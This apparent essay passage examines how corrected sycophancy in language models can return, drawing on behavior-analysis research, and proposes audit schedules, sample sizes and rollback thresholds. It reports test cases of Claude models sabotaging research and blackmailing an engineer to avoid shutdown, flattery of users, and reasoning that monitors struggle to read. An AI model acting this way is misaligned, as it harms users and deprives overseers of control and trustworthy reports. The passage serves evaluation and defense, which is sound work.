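Language models do something similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario. It did so much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the new name detached the model from the character that safety training had given it. Williams and colleagues' therapy model likewise reversed its advice when a note described the user as dependent on it. Neither team had first eliminated the behavior and then watched it return, so these are examples of context-dependent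 training, not strictly of renewal. Auditors face the same practical problem as with renewal, because a test in one setting can miss behavior that appears in another.

### When the replacement stops paying

A behavior can also return because its replacement is no longer rewarded enough. This is called *resurgence*, and it is the form of relapse that should most worry a company that has rewarded an alternative.

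Briggs and colleagues studied it in 20 people, mostly children with intellectual disabilities, whose destructive behavior earned them attention, favorite objects or a break from work. Clinicians taught them to ask for these things instead and stopped rewarding the destruction, which worked very well. But no parent can grant every request, so the clinicians then gradually made the rewards less available.

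Destructive behavior came back at least once in 19 of the 25 treatments and at 47 of the 111 steps. When it did, its peak rate rose on average from 13% to 66% of the original level, and sometimes exceeded that level. An accident can have the same effect as a planned reduction. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* gives the example of a child who asks properly for a tablet whose battery is dead.

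A company could make the same mistake by treating a correction as finished. In the earlier example, an extra reward for kind corrections held the assistant's agreement with the groomer's false claim to 24%. Suppose the company drops that reward from the next update to save the cost of grading, but keeps the thumbs ratings, which still favor agreement by $\beta\Delta = 2$. The new rate is

$$\frac{0.24\,e^{2}}{0.24\,e^{2} + 0.76} \approx 70\%$$

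Strictly speaking, this is relearning, because the thumbs ratings still reward agreement. In the clinic, the destructive behavior returned even though it was no longer rewarded. Nobody seems to have demonstrated that in a language model, and the formula predicts that agreement would stay at 24% if both rewards were removed.

### How much accidental reward a correction tolerates

Behavior analysts use the term *treatment integrity*, or fidelity, for how closely people follow a treatment plan. A caregiver can fail to reward good behavior, or can reward bad behavior by mistake. Earlier research on a treatment that rewards a person for periods without the unwanted behavior found that it can still work despite a small number of errors of either kind. Real caregivers make both kinds. *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors* (O'Neill, Rey and colleagues, 2026) was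 the first study to test both together in this treatment, using a laboratory task with accuracy levels from 100% down to 20%. There isn't yet a dependable rule for how many mistakes a treatment can tolerate.

When a model is trained against a detector, the pattern of the detector's mistakes can matter more than their number. In the groomer's assistant example, with a penalty on false agreement 1.5 times the reward gap, a detector that randomly misses one in five agreeing replies still gives an average penalty of $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ times the gap, and agreement falls from 20% to about 14%. The detector could randomly miss up to a third of these replies before agreement began to grow.

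If the grader always misses the same fifth of the replies it should catch, those replies keep their full reward and total agreement rises to about 31%. So a company should find out which replies its grader misses, not just its overall accuracy.

When a behavior comes back, the old diagnosis may no longer apply. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”* describes four people who returned to a treatment program after their problem behavior reappeared. A second functional analysis found the same cause as before in only one, whose caregivers had presumably stopped following the plan. The original treatment worked again for that person. For the other three, the second analysis was inconclusive.

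### Whether corrective training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed account of a correction that worked less well than its test results suggested. They studied how Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They did not study sycophancy.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations similar to the test. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

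The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This training worked as well on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better in an audit. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

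Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those cases. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Training the groomer's assistant on thousands of business plans with wrong sums would be the equivalent of training on the test. Teaching it why frank advice helps people might carry over to more subjects, but nobody has run this experiment on sycophancy. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's interpretability team states in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior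 only in narrow contexts.

Corrections also have to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues taught some copies of a small Claude model about Anthropic's principles, then gave all the copies reinforcement learning. The copies taught the principles behaved better than the others before the reinforcement learning and still did afterward. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the earlier teaching also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their methods would hold up against rewards that encourage cheating, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that favor flattery are rewards of that kind.

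The nearest evidence on sycophancy comes from Blank and colleagues, whose model caved to objections far more often after preference training on apparently neutral data. They tried six training methods that contrast a preferred reply with a rejected one, and all six produced at least as much caving as the original method, so switching to another method of this type offers no protection. However, nobody had corrected the model's caving beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether caving returns after correction. To test that properly, researchers would correct one copy of a model, leave another alone, give both the same unrelated fine-tuning and see whether the difference lasts. They don't appear to have published such a test for sycophancy.

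A correction that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. New fine-tuning examples are also worth checking. Yang and colleagues looked for internal signs of sycophancy as models processed their training data, and for every model the four datasets with the strongest signs came from supervised fine-tuning. A company that inspects only its preference data would miss them. Creature words persisted in GPT-5.5 partly because of supervised fine-tuning examples.

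### What to check after each update

An update here means any change to the weights, the system prompt or the memory feature, since all three can change how the assistant treats people. This schedule would suit a company that has already corrected sycophancy once:

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every update | False agreement, undue praise and caving, on a regular set of prompts |
| Every major release | Sealed tests, long conversations and small groups of users |
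| First days after release | A random sample of real conversations, and counts of possible substitute behaviors |
| Every few months | New prompts based on recent use, and the grader's agreement with people |

The old and new versions should answer the same prompts, and the same grader should score both. If the company has also updated its AI grader, an apparent rise in flattery may only mean that the new grader is stricter.

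Yao and colleagues warn that a model may give in less often only because it has become more confident. The test should therefore also record the model's accuracy and confidence when the user doesn't object, and should include users who are right to object. In long conversations, it also helps to record the turn at which the model first gives in.

**Sealed tests** are tests that nobody uses to develop the correction. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes experiments in which Claude searched for ways to fix faults in other models. Anthropic judged the fixes on tests that Claude had not seen during the search, and excluded methods that damaged general abilities. A company can do the same with human researchers. If the regular score improves and the sealed score doesn't, the correction probably works only on cases like those in the regular tests. A sealed test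 becomes less reliable as the company uses its scores to choose between versions, because those choices gradually fit the product to the test.

**Small groups** need their own tests, since an average can hide them. Suppose flattery occurs in 2% of all conversations, then rises to 50% among the 2% of users whose stored notes suggest dependence on the assistant. The overall rate becomes

$$0.98 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 50\% \approx 3\%$$

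which looks like a slight worsening for everyone. A few dozen test conversations with that kind of note would reveal the real problem. The company should run the same prompts with different notes, and also in different languages and subject areas.

**Substitute behaviors** are easiest to spot by listing what the assistant might do instead of the corrected behavior and counting how often it does each. After a correction for flattery, it might refuse more often, hedge, ask needless questions or contradict users who are right. Since no list will be complete, someone should also read the replies that earn the highest rewards.

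Reading the model's written reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### How many conversations a check needs

Small increases take a surprisingly large test to detect. Suppose the old version flatters people in 2% of conversations and the company wants to notice if the new one does so in 3%. It will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The standard formula for the number of conversations with each version is

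$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here that gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

so the company needs about 3,800 conversations with each version, or 7,600 in total. With only 1,000 of each, it would detect the rise about 30% of the time.

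The 3,800 conversations must be separate. Ten answers to each of 380 prompts would provide less information, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. The company would have to sample about 190,000 real conversations at random to get 3,800 with a group that makes up 2% of traffic, which is another reason to test small groups deliberately.

Slow drift is even harder to detect. If each update adds 0.3 percentage points, detecting the first increase, from 2% to 2.3%, would take about 37,000 conversations per version. Each update could pass a comparison with the previous version while the rate climbed to 3.5% over five updates. The company should therefore keep one early, well-tested version as a fixed reference. Detecting the difference between 2% and 3.5% takes fewer than 1,900 conversations per version.

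An individual user can do a rough version of this by saving ten questions with known answers and asking them again after an update. This can reveal that an assistant that used to correct mistakes now usually agrees with them, but ten questions are too few to detect a rise in the rate of agreement from 2% to 3%.

### When to roll back

The company should set its threshold for withdrawing an update before it sees the results, because people may be reluctant to withdraw a new version that has become popular. For example, if 76 of 3,800 conversations with the old version showed flattery and 114 of 3,800 with the new one did, the rise would be 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. A reasonable starting rule would be to withdraw an update if the rise is at least 1 point and exceeds its margin of error, as it does here. A smaller rise would call for more testing before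 the update reaches more users.

Testing many behaviors at once produces false alarms. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. The company can repeat a failed test on new conversations before acting on a mild fault, but it shouldn't wait when the harm is severe. A few confirmed cases of the assistant encouraging people to stop essential medication are enough reason to withdraw the update before measuring how often this happens.

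A rollback also needs a good version to go back to, so the company should run the full set of tests on its fallback version in advance.
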